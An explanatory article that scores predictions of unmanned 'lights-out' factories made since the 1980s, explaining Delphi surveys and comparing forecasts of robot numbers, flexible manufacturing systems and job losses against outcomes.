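# Predictions of Lights-Out Factories Since the 1980s and How They Turned Out

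## What counts as a lights-out factory, and how to score a prediction of one

A lights-out factory makes goods with nobody on the factory floor, so its owner could in principle turn off the lights. Machines cut, weld or assemble the product, and people come in only to set up the work, repair equipment or take away the output. It is also called an "unmanned factory", as in Shaw's *Towards the Unmanned Factory* (1983), or a "dark factory", a term now common in China.

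Since the late 1970s, engineers, companies, consultants and governments have predicted lights-out factories, often with a date attached. Many of those dates have passed, but checking the predictions is difficult because people use the term for different things. TWI, a British engineering research organisation, describes a factory that stands empty for a large part of its operating time in *What is and why operate a lights out factory*. Li (2021), in the newspaper column on Chinese vocabulary *Catch Phrase*, describes a site where machines do everything from receiving raw materials to delivering finished goods. A plant with a busy day shift and an empty night shift fits TWI's description but not Li's.

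### The machines behind the idea

The automatic factory was already a familiar idea in the 1950s, when magazines wrote about it and Philip K. Dick published "Autofac" (1955), a short story about one. Over the next three decades, new machinery, mostly in metalworking, led engineers to take the idea seriously.

Metalworking firms make most of their parts in batches of a few dozen to a few hundred. *Programmable Automation Technologies* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1984) put the batch share at about 75 percent of American metal parts, though the engineer who had popularised that figure could no longer trace its source. A batch is too small to justify buying a machine that makes only one part, so skilled people did much of the work. Machines that could switch between parts by changing a program offered a way to automate that work.

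The numerically controlled (NC) machine tool came first. A machinist steers the cut by hand on an ordinary machine tool, but early NC machines had a controller that read instructions from punched tape and drove the motors. The US Air Force sponsored the first experiments between 1948 and 1953, and manufacturers began selling NC machines in 1955 (Ayres, 1989, *Future Trends in Factory Automation*). Machining centres, which change their own cutting tools, followed in 1958. In the 1970s small computers replaced the tape, an arrangement called computer numerical control (CNC).

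Most NC machines still had an operator standing by. Operators adjusted the speed to suit the batch of metal, listened to the tool so they could replace it before it broke, and watched for accidents such as a blocked coolant line or a tool cutting into a misplaced clamp.

Industrial robots went on sale in 1959. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with a controller at one end and a gripper, welding gun or other tool at the other. Workers usually taught it a task by leading it through the motions once. Most robots of the early 1980s could not sense their surroundings. Office of Technology Assessment staff visited one welding job where a robot would have left a useless blob of metal instead of a joint if the frame had been half an inch out of place.

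A flexible manufacturing system (FMS) is a group of several NC machines run by one computer, with carts, conveyors or robots carrying parts between them. Engineers first tried this around 1967. An FMS can make only a family of parts that are similar in shape, size, material and precision. For example, the same machines cannot produce both flat-sided housings and round shafts.

Ayres reproduced a comparison from 1976, by the US General Accounting Office, of who performs each step of a machining job:

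| Step | Ordinary machine | NC machine | Machining centre | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the part to the machine | person | person | person | computer |
| Load and fix it in place | person | person | person | computer |
| Select and insert the tool | person | person | computer | computer |
| Set the speeds | person | computer | computer | computer |
| Control the cutting | person | computer | computer | computer |
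| Sequence tools and motions | person | person | computer | computer |
| Unload the part | person | person | person | computer |

The FMS column overstates how automated these systems were. In the systems that the Office of Technology Assessment described, workers typically clamped each block of metal into a carrier before the computer took over. People had to prepare for the untended hours, when a machine or line runs with no one present. Factories introduced these hours gradually. According to TWI, they first loaded machines at the end of the day shift and left them to finish, and only later fed them automatically.

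Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), the most ambitious of these ideas, was a programme of the 1970s and 1980s to link design, planning, machining, handling and inspection through computers. The data in a drawing could then become a cutting program without being reworked by hand. Many industrialists pictured CIM factories with few or no workers. Others expected factories to automate piecemeal, where it was profitable. In 1984 the Office thought widespread CIM and virtually unmanned factories were unlikely before 2000.

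### Four targets

"Virtually unmanned" could mean several things. Predictions of lights-out factories aim at four targets:

- An untended process: one machine or line works for a stated time with no person present.
- An untended shift: the floor keeps producing through a night or a weekend with nobody on it.
- A hall without direct labour: at no hour does anyone in the production hall work on the product itself. Maintenance staff, engineers, planners and supervisors may still be there.
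- An empty site: nobody works anywhere at the plant, including the loading dock and the offices.

Strictly defined, lights-out operation is production that runs for a stated time with nobody on the factory floor, so an untended shift qualifies. "Dark factory" is a looser term for a plant that its owner describes as running without production workers, whichever target the owner has in mind.

Take an invented plant that makes pump housings and employs 200 people. Twelve of them work on the floor from seven in the morning to seven in the evening, clamping castings onto pallets, changing worn tools and checking dimensions. The other 188 work in maintenance, design, planning, shipping and sales. At seven in the evening everyone goes home, and the machines work through the loaded pallets until morning. Suppose four people had each made a prediction about this plant:

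| Prediction | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A machining line will run ten hours with nobody present" | untended process | hit |
| "The floor will produce through the night with nobody on it" | untended shift | hit |
| "Nobody in the hall will work on the product" | hall without direct labour | miss: 12 people do, by day |
| "The plant will run without people" | empty site | miss: 200 people work there |

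The owner can call this plant a dark factory, and a critic can reject the label because 200 people are on the payroll, even though both agree on the facts. The same problem arises with real plants. The Office described a Fanuc factory near Mount Fuji where 19 workers attended the machining floor by day and none did at night, when one person watched from a control room.

Even when the target is fixed, whether a prediction came true can depend on the measure. Suppose that on one night in five, a jam of metal shavings stops the pump plant at nine in the evening, and nobody is there to clear it. The longest untended run is still twelve hours, but the average falls to ten, and the plant needs one intervention every five nights. An intervention is any occasion when a person must act to keep production going or correct it. Ayres proposed measuring progress by both the longest continuous unmanned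 time and the ratio of unmanned to manned time. A prediction about the longest run is much easier to fulfil because one good night is enough.

Direct labour is also an unreliable measure because, as Ayres warned, its definition depends on industry traditions and the wording of union contracts. If the owner of the pump plant renames the twelve workers "technicians" and books their wages under maintenance, direct labour falls to zero even though all twelve still work on the floor.

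Scoring a prediction also depends on how many plants it covers. One working example fulfils "there will be an unmanned factory by 1990" but is almost no evidence for "unmanned factories will be common by 1990". Ayres wanted to separate what a technology can do from how far it has spread, but conceded that this is hard with CIM because a method that works for one product may not work for the next. The Office of Technology Assessment gave separate estimates for the solution of a technical problem in the laboratory, its first commercial use and its wide availability. Few of the people who predicted lights-out factories made such distinctions.

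### How a Delphi survey produces a date

Some of the best-documented predictions come from Delphi surveys, in which organisers question a group of experts in two or more rounds and, before each new round, show them how the group answered the last one. The experts do not debate in person, where a fluent speaker can win support for a weak argument and people are reluctant to abandon positions they have taken publicly.

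Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe an early example, run at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and divided them into six panels, one of them on automation. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. On the panel for scientific breakthroughs, it went like this:

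1. The experts listed inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. The organisers boiled the replies down to 49 items.
2. For each item, the experts spread their probabilities over a series of periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance.
3. The organisers announced the items on which the experts roughly agreed and invited objections. They put 17 of the others to the panel again, some in new words, and asked anyone with an unusual date for reasons.
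4. The experts saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons, and gave their dates once more.

The median date is the middle one when the experts' years are sorted from earliest to latest, so half of the respondents expect the event by then. The second-round median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975. A quarter of the experts had named a year before 1972 and a quarter a year after 1988, so the median alone does not show how much they disagreed. Organisers prefer the median to the average partly because some experts answer "never", which cannot be averaged with years.

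Median dates can be unstable. The median date for an item on drugs that change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, a swing of 67 years in about four months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed. They suspected that the sharper wording had narrowed the spread of answers, but were less sure that it had moved the median. Respondents could interpret a phrase like "unmanned factory" in at least as many ways.

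Feedback between rounds also has a drawback. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reviewed the surveys Japan has run about every five years since 1971. Some respondents move towards the majority view when they see it, and a median can hide a minority that was right. In the 1997 survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. They had answered just before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997.

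### The scoring rule

To score a prediction, we first record who made it, when they made it, what they expected and by what date. We also record the threshold for counting it as true, meaning which of the four targets must be met, for how many hours and in how many plants. We then give the prediction one of four marks.

- Hit: events met the whole threshold by the due date.
- Partial: events met some of it by then, for example untended machining where the prediction also covered assembly.
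- Miss: the date passed and the event had not happened, even if it happened later.
- Unscorable: the prediction had no date or no testable threshold, or there is too little evidence about the outcome.

Where the wording fits two targets, the prediction gets a mark for each.

Each prediction gets a slip as well as a mark. The slip is the number of years from the forecast date to the date the event happened, or to today if it has not happened. A prediction made in 1980 for 1990 that came true in 2003 is a miss with a slip of 13 years. One that was due in 1990 and still has not come true in 2026 has a slip of 36 years, which grows every year. The slip is negative when the event happens early, as with livestock cloning, which came 18 years before the Japanese median forecast.

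The Japanese reviewers used similar marks (fully realised, partially realised, not realised), and Yokoo reports that about 70 percent of the topics in the surveys of 1971 to 1992 had come true by the 2009 assessment. That figure includes topics that came true only in part, which should be counted separately. The reviewers also did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say when something was realised. A topic due in 1985 that arrived in 2005 would count as realised. The figure is therefore decent evidence that the experts picked plausible technologies, but weak evidence about their timing. Lights-out production is also hard to date because untended night shifts spread gradually, so for some predictions the arrival date should be recorded as a range of years.

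Yokoo's examples also include forecasts whose dates keep slipping. In 1971 the experts expected a comprehensive traffic control system for large cities by 1983. In 1992 they expected a similar system by 2003, so the expected date had slipped 20 years in the 21 years between the two forecasts.

### Calibration, bias and slip

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about seven in ten of the events they call 70 percent likely should happen. Most lights-out predictions, such as an executive's announcement of an unmanned plant by 1990, come without probabilities, so we can't strictly test the forecasters' calibration.

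One can measure the share of predictions that came true, the slip, and bias, meaning a tendency to err in one direction. Median dates can be used to test for bias. Gordon and Helmer treated theirs as "break-even" dates, with the event as likely to come before as after. If median dates are unbiased, about half of the events should have happened by their median dates.

If a survey gave median dates for 20 events, about ten should have happened by their dates. If each event had an independent even chance of doing so, four or fewer would happen on time in only about six surveys out of a thousand, so a score that low would suggest that the experts' dates were too early. But the events in a survey of factory automation are not independent. If machine vision comes late, automatic inspection and robot assembly probably will too, so sixteen missed dates may result from one or two wrong guesses.

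Expecting only half of companies' announced opening dates to hold is a lenient standard. A company that commits money to a date presumably thinks it will probably meet that date, so well over half should hold.

The final slip of a prediction that is still open is unknown but at least as long as its slip so far, so any average that includes open predictions is a minimum. Leaving them out would be worse, because they include the predictions that were furthest off.

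## Expert surveys and market forecasts, scored

Experts and market analysts made many forecasts with specific dates about the factories of the 1980s and 1990s, and most of the dates were too early. But two panels underestimated how many robots American firms would buy in 1985, and some forecasters who expected slow progress were right or nearly right.

Some of these forecasts are about unmanned plants, and others are about equipment they would need, such as robots and linked machine tools, which is easier to count. A forecast of a quantity counts as a hit if the quantity reached the predicted level by the due date.

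### The automatic factory of 1985

In 1975 M. Eugene Merchant, an engineer at the American machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, summarised a Delphi survey by CIRP, an international body for research on production engineering. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes the summary. The experts largely agreed on 94 events, and 24 of those pointed to a computer-run automatic factory well before the end of the century. Merchant picked out three median dates:

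- 1980: software that automates and optimises every step of making a part is in wide use.
- 1985: complete plants run fully automatically under a central computer.
- 1990: more than half of new machine tools go into linked systems, with automatic handling of parts between machines, instead of standing alone.

The first forecast was wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) described computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) as very young, with virtually every installation a prototype. According to Ayres, the software for designing parts and the software for making them were still largely separate in 1988, so the forecast was at least eight years too early.

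The second was at best a partial success. "A reality" arguably requires only one plant, and by 1984 Fanuc's machining floor near Mount Fuji was running unattended through the night. But that was one floor on one shift, and it depended on careful preparation. Ayres cites the engineers Paul Wright and David Bourne on what unattended machining required in the late 1980s. The work could not demand accuracy finer than two thousandths of an inch. Staff had to supervise many runs of each program before leaving it unattended, avoid awkward shapes, set cautious cutting speeds and prepare all the tools and clamps by hand.

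Baudin also objects that the panel imagined one central computer running everything, when minicomputers and small programmable controllers were already taking over industrial control. He adds that Merchant seems to equate manufacturing with metalworking, so even a fully accurate forecast would have covered only a fraction of manufacturing.

### A success that came from the wrong denominator

In 1977–78 the Society of Manufacturing Engineers (SME), an American professional body, ran its own Delphi survey, which produced a forecast similar to CIRP's third, on linked machine tools. The panel expected 15 percent of new machine tools to go into FMSs or similar systems by 1987, and 50 percent by 1990. Ayres took these figures from a 1980 paper by Merchant, who also passed on the CIRP forecast, so the two forecasts may not be independent.

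In 1989, Ayres judged that progress was somewhat ahead of the SME forecast. His main evidence came from Finland, where firms were buying about 300 numerically controlled (NC) machines a year and putting 60 of them, or 20 percent, into flexible manufacturing systems. That is above the forecast 15 percent, but the forecast covered all new machine tools, and the Finnish figure counts only NC machines.

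The correction is simple:

share of all new tools in linked systems = (NC share of new tools) × (share of NC tools in linked systems)

NC machines made up about a third of American machine-tool purchases in 1983. Multiplying that share by the Finnish 20 percent gives about 7 percent, less than half of what the panel expected. Finland itself would have reached 15 percent only if three-quarters of the machine tools it bought had been NC machines.

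Ayres also cited an estimate by the Commission of the European Communities that 40 percent of spending on NC machines in the main industrial countries went to manufacturing cells or FMSs. Applying the same one-third share gives 13 percent, which is close to the forecast, but this calculation again starts from NC machines only, and it includes cells, which are smaller groups of machines. Ayres's last piece of evidence was a market study projecting that up to 70 percent of all American machine tools would work in cells or FMSs by 1997, but that study was itself a forecast, so it could not show that another forecast was coming true.

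The 1987 figure therefore looks like a miss, though perhaps a narrow one if measured by spending. The 1990 figure is a much clearer miss, because even if every new machine tool had been an NC machine, only 40 percent of them would have been in linked systems at the European ratio.

The gap is far wider when measured in machines instead of money. The 103,000 NC machines in American factories in 1983 were about 5 percent of all machine tools, which implies a total of about two million. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about a third of the total was at least 20 years old, so firms must have bought the rest at an average of nearly 70,000 a year. The Yankee Group, a market research firm, expected the number of American FMSs to rise from 46 in early 1985 to 280 by 1990. At a generous ten machines per system, that adds about 2,300 machines, or fewer than 500 a year. This optimistic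 forecast therefore implied that well under 1 percent of new American machines would go into such systems, while two expert panels expected more than half, which would be over about 35,000 a year. The CIRP panel was looking beyond the United States, and some linked cells would not count as FMSs, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

### Robot shipments in 1980, 1985 and 1990

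The US National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, held two workshops on robotics with the Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association. Each brought together 31 researchers, robot makers and robot users for a quick Delphi survey. At the first, in 1977, participants answered one round before they arrived, discussed the results and handed in a second round before they left, as Evans, Albus and Barbera (1978), in *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop*, describe. The National Bureau of Standards' *Research Workshop* records a second meeting in 1979, with three rounds. Both panels forecast how many robots the American industry would ship:

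| Year | 1977 panel | 1979 panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,300 | 1,170 |
| 1985 | 3,300 | 4,800 |
| 1990 | 12,200 | 17,100 |

Both forecasts for 1980 fall between two counts of that year's robot sales. The US International Trade Commission, whose figures the Office of Technology Assessment reprints, counted 808 robots shipped by American producers to American customers. Laura Conigliaro, an investment analyst who followed the industry, put sales at 1,450. Exports explain some of the difference, and there was also no settled definition of a robot. The forecasts were roughly right, but whether to score them as hits or misses depends on which count is used.

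The panels' forecasts for 1985 were, if anything, too low. American factories had about 6,300 robots at the end of 1982, and producers expected to ship another 2,700 domestically in 1983, for a total of about 9,000. Ayres thought the number in service had probably reached 25,000 sometime in 1986. If so, firms installed more than 5,000 a year after 1983. Imports had less than a tenth of the market in the early 1980s, so American manufacturers probably shipped far more than 3,300 robots in 1985, and about as many as the 4,800 that the second panel expected.

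Then growth slowed. The robot industry counted about 40,000 robots in the United States in 1990, 100,000 around 2000 and 150,000 around 2005. The total had been 25,000 in 1986, so it grew by an average of less than 4,000 a year, net, through 1990. That is incompatible with shipments of 12,200 or 17,100 in 1990 alone, so both forecasts were far too high.

In 1977, one participant objected that past estimates of the robots' arrival were "far too high and I believe they still are", arguing that the economics of robots were not changing fast enough to justify such growth. The estimates for 1985 turned out not to be too high, but those for 1990 were.

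In 1977, the middle half of the panel gave figures between 5,000 and 20,000 for 1990. Two years later, that range had narrowed to between 10,000 and 20,000, although the forecasts had moved further from the actual figure.

### How many robots by 1990?

Forecasts of the total number of robots in the United States missed in the same direction. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, collected the best-known ones for 1990:

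- 150,000, from Joseph Engelberger, president of the robot maker Unimation
- 150,000, implied by a second SME Delphi survey, which the society ran with the University of Michigan and published in 1982
- 122,000, from Conigliaro
- about 95,000, from Paul Aron of Daiwa Securities
- 75,000 to 100,000, from the Robot Institute of America

All of these forecasts were too high, as the actual figure was about 40,000. Robot sellers' obvious reason to expect high sales can't fully explain the error, because up to 90 percent of the participants in the 1982 SME survey worked for companies that used robots, and their answers implied as many robots as Engelberger's forecast.

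That survey's figure also depends on several assumptions. The panel forecast sales of nearly $2 billion for 1990 or 1991, which Hunt and Hunt converted into a number of robots. They subtracted the sales of accompanying equipment, which left $1 billion, and divided by the panel's expected average price of $30,000 to get 33,333 robots a year. American producers were charging about $50,000 per robot in 1983. At that price, $1 billion would have bought only 20,000.

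Hunt and Hunt, two economists at an employment research institute in Michigan, forecast 50,000 to 100,000 robots. They considered 100,000 the maximum, while others considered it likely or even low. They gave several reasons for caution. Few engineers had any experience with robots. One company that advertised for a robot engineer received only one application from someone with any such experience, and that experience was minor. The robot itself was usually less than 40 percent of the cost of an installation, so cheaper robots would not help much. Companies wanted their money back within two or three years, but getting the most out of robots often meant reorganising the factory. Hunt and Hunt also expected small firms to avoid robots for the foreseeable future, as they had avoided numerically controlled machines.

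These reasons hold up well, but even the lower end of the forecast was about 10,000 robots too high. It was still the closest of the group, and its error shows how hard the task was. Hunt and Hunt calculated that 6,800 robots at the end of 1982 would become 55,470 by the end of 1990 at 30 percent annual growth, and 100,354 at 40 percent. Actual growth was about 25 percent a year, which would be very fast for most products but was too slow for any forecast on the list to be correct.

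Much of the expected growth also depended on uses that were still rare. At the end of 1982, only 73 of the 6,301 robots in American factories did assembly work, according to Aron's figures in the Office of Technology Assessment report. Hunt and Hunt expected between 9,200 and 23,800 assembly robots by 1990, but acknowledged that reaching those numbers would require better technology.

Most of the shortfall was probably in industries that were expected to follow car makers in adopting robots. Car makers owned about 40 percent of American robots in 1982. If they kept that share, they had about 16,000 in 1990, within the 15,000 to 25,000 that Hunt and Hunt forecast for them. That would leave about 24,000 for all other manufacturers, below the forecast of at least 35,000.

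In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment repeated the industry's forecast of 50,000 to 150,000 robots by 1990 and annual sales of $1 billion to $2 billion. It warned that changes of this size were uncertain and depended on a strong economy. The number of robots fell below the forecast range, and sales almost certainly did too. In the early 1980s a robot with its accessories and installation cost roughly $100,000, so selling 4,000 a year would have brought in about $400 million.

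### Jobs lost to robots

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little estimated that robots could eliminate up to four million American factory jobs by 1990. As a forecast of scale, that figure was many times too high, although "up to" makes the estimate almost impossible to refute because any smaller loss would also fit it.

Hunt and Hunt assumed that each robot would do the work of about two people, so they expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs. At that rate, the 40,000 robots of 1990 would have replaced about 80,000 workers. Eliminating four million jobs would have required either two million robots, which the United States still does not have, or for each of the 40,000 to replace 100 people.

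The same figure of four million appears, with a different meaning, in Ayres and Miller's *Robotics and the Conservation of Human Resources* (1982). They asked members of the Robot Institute of America what share of the jobs in each occupation a robot could do, and 16 firms answered. The firms thought that robots already on the market could do about 44 percent of production painters' jobs but only 10 percent of assemblers', and that the next generation, with simple vision or touch, might do 66 and 30 percent. Extending the results to all manufacturing, Ayres and Miller calculated that robots with basic senses could in theory replace about 4 million of 10.4 million machine operators, labourers and metalworking craft workers.

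Ayres and Miller added that this would take at least 20 years. Their estimate covered what machines could do if every firm bought them, not what firms would buy in a given decade. It was also rough, since the firms' answers about existing robots ranged from 10 to 90 percent for operators of NC machines. Ayres and Miller also thought it "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all manufacturing operatives by about 2010. That did not happen, but they had only called it conceivable, so it can't really be counted as a failed forecast.

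Some popular forecasts were much further off. Hunt and Hunt cite one by the futurists Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole, who expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians in the United States by 1990. With 40,000 robots, that would have been 37 technicians per robot. Pat Choate expected 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers to lose their jobs to robots and foreign production, many of them by the late 1980s. American manufacturing had about 14 million production workers in 1980.

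### Sales of flexible manufacturing systems

The Yankee Group's forecast of 280 FMSs by 1990 is harder to score. The number of American systems grew from 4 at the start of 1975 to 46 at the start of 1985, or about 28 percent a year. At that rate, there would have been about 156 at the start of 1990 and 200 at the end. To reach 280 even by the end of 1990, the number would have had to grow 35 percent a year from 1985.

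This expectation had some basis, since Ayres noted that firms had already planned or ordered many of the systems, but plans are weaker evidence than working installations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that few customers bought flexible manufacturing systems because they were expensive, took two to five years to plan and were difficult to run at first.

Whether there were 280 in 1990 also depends on what counts as an FMS. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe published both a high and a low count for West Germany because definitions differed. The Yankee Group's forecast can't be scored without a 1990 count that uses the group's own definition.

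Ayres also quotes a more doubtful forecast, that American spending on FMSs would rise from $262 million in 1984 to $1.8 billion in 1990. At his prices of $5 million for a small system and $20 million for a large one, $1.8 billion would buy between 90 and 360 systems in a single year. The upper figure is more than the Yankee Group expected the whole country to own. The forecast for 1990 also exceeds total orders for American machine tools of all kinds in 1982, which were $1.5 billion, down from a peak of $5.6 billion in 1979. Either the spending forecast covered much more than FMSs, or it was inconsistent with the Yankee Group's forecast.

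### Forecasts for 1997 and later

The market study's forecast that up to 70 percent of American machine tools would be in cells or FMSs by 1997 was almost certain to be wrong. Factories keep machine tools for decades. If they replaced about 70,000 of their two million machines a year, they would replace only about a third of them in the ten years the forecast covered. Even if every new machine had gone into a cell or FMS, getting near 70 percent would have required firms to connect hundreds of thousands of old machines, most of which had no computer control.

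Wright and Bourne set a later date for a more difficult task, expecting unattended machine tools to diagnose and recover from their own errors by 2010. A new part rarely comes out right the first time. According to figures Ayres takes from their book, each of the 6th to 15th parts typically has a 20 percent chance of being out of tolerance, and each of the next ten has a 10 percent chance. Without such tools, a skilled machinist finds the cause, often a mistake in the program or the set-up, and fixes it on the spot.

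The forecast had partly come true by 2010. Machine tools could detect a broken cutter, switch to a spare and measure the finished part, but machinists still sorted out new programs and unexpected faults. Ayres had suspected that 20 years was too short. He pointed out that computers still could not beat the best chess players after decades of effort, and thought it implausible that they would master machining any sooner. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but machining took longer, as he expected.

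Several of his other cautious forecasts have also held. He thought robots would not replace all factory operatives for at least 30 to 40 years, and that people would not be able to converse with machines in ordinary language until well after 2000. He still expected direct labour to become insignificant by the 2010s or 2020s. But he had already seen inflated hopes in 1974, when the country had about 1,100 robots, and he warned that market forecasts in this field had been "consistently overoptimistic". He estimated that robots, FMSs and machine vision had reached perhaps 1 percent of their potential, so past growth was almost useless for predicting future growth.

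The Office of Technology Assessment was also right to doubt that unmanned factories would arrive soon. It said that for at least the next 10 to 15 years, until between 1994 and 1999, there was "only a remote possibility" that plants making separate items, such as bolts or aircraft, would run without production workers.

In 1998 the US National Research Council published *Visionary Manufacturing Challenges for 2020*, which drew on another Delphi survey. It set out broad goals, such as reconfiguring factories quickly and cutting waste to almost nothing. Another goal was to integrate human and technical resources, so people still had a place in the factory of 2020. These goals can't be scored as predictions because they have no testable thresholds.

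### What a panel of experts can know

The workshop panels were better at judging which technologies would work than how fast firms would adopt them. In 1977 the participants expected robots with simple vision, able to find edges and holes, to be on sale by 1978, and half of all new robots to have such vision by 1990. Vision systems reached the market in the late 1970s, but by early 1983 only 400 to 500 were in use in factories, and vendors sold at most 30 percent of such systems with robots. That suggests about 150 robots with vision, or 2 percent of the total.

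Experts could learn about the availability of the technology from their own laboratories, but its adoption depended on thousands of firms whose costs and alternatives they did not know. One participant at the 1977 workshop criticized the panel's "bland consensus" about what robots needed to be able to do. He or she suspected that few people knew, because they had not tried the jobs and worked out whether a robot would be profitable.

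Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence than it seems. At least eight of the 31 people at the 1979 workshop had also attended the one in 1977. The 1990 forecasts of robot numbers all failed because they wrongly assumed that growth of 35 to 45 percent a year would last for a decade.

Repeated surveys can show whether experts are postponing their expectations. In 1977 the panel expected half of all robots shipped in 1983 to have a sense of touch, but in 1979 the new panel expected only 38 percent in 1985. The lower, later forecast was a warning sign four years before the first of those dates.

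The Japanese government's surveys have a much higher success rate, 70 percent, but that includes forecasts that came true late. By the same standard, Engelberger's forecast of 150,000 robots would count as realised, although the total was reached about 15 years late.

### The scores

In the table, "at least" means that the event had still not happened that many years after the due date, according to the latest evidence above. The slips for robot numbers are estimates that assume steady growth between the industry's round figures for 1990, 2000 and 2005.

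| Source | Claim | Due | Outcome | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRP Delphi, reported 1975 | Software for full automation of part-making in wide use | 1980 | Miss | at least 8 |
| CIRP Delphi | Complete plants automated under a central computer | 1985 | Partial: one machining floor, at night | at least 4 |
| CIRP Delphi | Over half of new machine tools in linked systems | 1990 | Miss | unknown |
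| SME Delphi, 1977–78 | 15% of new machine tools in FMSs or similar | 1987 | Probable miss: about 7–13% | unknown |
| SME Delphi, 1977–78 | 50% of new machine tools in FMSs or similar | 1990 | Miss | unknown |
| Bureau of Standards panels, 1977 and 1979 | 1,300 and 1,170 robots shipped | 1980 | Unscorable: 808 or 1,450 | – |
| Bureau of Standards panels | 3,300 and 4,800 robots shipped | 1985 | Probable hits: about 5,000 | none |
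| Bureau of Standards panels | 12,200 and 17,100 robots shipped | 1990 | Miss: probably under 5,000 | unknown |
| Engelberger; SME Delphi, 1982 | 150,000 US robots | 1990 | Miss: about 40,000 | about 15 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 US robots | 1990 | Miss | about 12 |
| Aron | About 95,000 US robots | 1990 | Miss | about 9 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 US robots | 1990 | Miss | about 7–10 |
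| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 US robots | 1990 | Miss, but the closest | about 2 for the low end |
| Industry range in the Office of Technology Assessment report | 50,000–150,000 US robots; sales of $1–2 billion | 1990 | Miss | about 2–15 for the robots |
| Arthur D. Little | Up to 4 million US factory jobs lost to robots | 1990 | Miss: about 80,000 | 36, still open |
| Yankee Group | 280 US FMSs | 1990 | Unscorable | – |
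| Market study, 1987 | Up to 70% of US machine tools in cells or FMSs | 1997 | Miss | unknown |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Factories without production workers remain a remote possibility | 1994–99 | Hit | none |
| Wright and Bourne | Unattended machine tools recover from their own errors | 2010 | Partial | unknown |
| Ayres | Robots will not have replaced all factory operatives | 2018–28 | Hit so far | none |
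| National Research Council, 1998 | Broad goals for manufacturing | 2020 | Unscorable | – |

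## Comparisons across plants and national statistics

The expert panels misjudged how many machines firms would buy. In the 1980s, two research projects compared dozens of plants to study how well firms used the machines they bought. National statistics cover far more factories, but they count workers, output and robots, not the hours that factories run with nobody on the floor.

### Flexible manufacturing systems in Japan and the United States

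"Postindustrial Manufacturing," a 1986 *Harvard Business Review* article by Harvard Business School professor Ramchandran Jaikumar, compared 35 American flexible manufacturing systems (FMSs) with 60 Japanese ones. Jaikumar thought companies in the two countries used similar machines for similar work, but the Japanese got far more out of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money*.

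| Average per system | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 7 | 6 |
| Different parts made | 10 | 93 |
| New parts introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Yearly volume of each part | 1,727 | 258 |
| Parts made per day | 88 | 120 |
| Utilisation | 52% | 84% |
| Hours of metal cutting per day | 8.3 | 20.2 |
| Systems that ran untended (total) | 0 of 35 | 18 of 60 |

Utilisation here means the share of the available time that the machines spent cutting metal.

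Jaikumar's sample was large for its time. Ayres cites a United Nations count of 46 FMSs in the United States and 100 in Japan at the start of 1985. If Jaikumar used a similar definition of an FMS, he covered about three-quarters of the American systems and 60 percent of the Japanese ones.

The American firms had bought machines that could switch between parts but used them to make a few parts in large numbers. One maker of heavy equipment in the Midwest produced only eight different parts a year on its system. Productivity rose because the machines stood idle for less time between parts, but managers discouraged workers from making changes. A Seiko watch plant in Japan, with 150 robots, could make 3,000 different watches and took about 15 seconds to switch models. Its 40 workers were engineers who introduced three new products a day instead of tending machines. If nobody else handled the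 watches, the plant came very close to running without direct labour.

Untended nights can't explain most of the difference between Japanese and American machine hours. Even if the 18 untended Japanese systems cut metal 24 hours a day, the other 42 must have averaged 18.6 hours, more than twice the American figure, for all 60 to average 20.2. Most Japanese firms therefore kept their machines busy through the night with people present.

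The two utilisation rates also seem to refer to working days of different lengths. The American figure of 8.3 hours is 52 percent of a 16-hour day, or two shifts, while 20.2 hours is 84 percent of a 24-hour day. Over 24 hours, the American systems cut metal 35 percent of the time.

The Japanese systems cut metal for 2.4 times as long each day as the American ones but made only 36 percent more parts. Each part took about an hour of machine time in Japan and 40 minutes in the United States. The Japanese parts may have been more complicated, or the machines may have cut more slowly, one of the precautions required for unattended machining.

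Even the American systems were busy compared with ordinary workshops. According to figures Ayres reproduces from the trade journal *American Machinist*, machines in a typical small-batch shop cut metal for only 6 percent of the year. Plant closures for holidays and vacations took up 34 percent, and unused second and third shifts another 44 percent. Machines in mass-production plants cut metal for 22 percent of the year. Most of a machine's year was therefore available for untended work, if the machine could run safely without an operator.

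### Why Jaikumar blamed management

Jaikumar concluded that management, not hardware, made the difference. College-educated engineers made up more than 40 percent of the workforce in the Japanese companies he studied and 8 percent in the American ones. The Japanese companies had trained all their workers on computer-controlled machines, while the American companies had trained fewer than a quarter of theirs. He thought that managers now had to look after "intellectual assets", meaning experimentation and innovation, and that the Japanese had understood this first.

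Engineering skill is plausibly linked to untended hours. An FMS can run through the night only if nothing stops it, so someone has to find and remove the cause of each stoppage. A system that stopped at random, once every four hours on average, would have about a 14 percent chance of completing an eight-hour night without a stop. If engineers removed three-quarters of the causes, it would stop once every 16 hours on average, and its chance would rise to 61 percent with the same machines.

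The Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar view of American industry two years earlier. It found that companies had for decades put relatively little effort into improving their manufacturing processes, partly because manufacturing engineering had less prestige than other engineering fields. It expected automation to disappoint firms that did not also redesign their products, reduce their inventories and organise jobs better.

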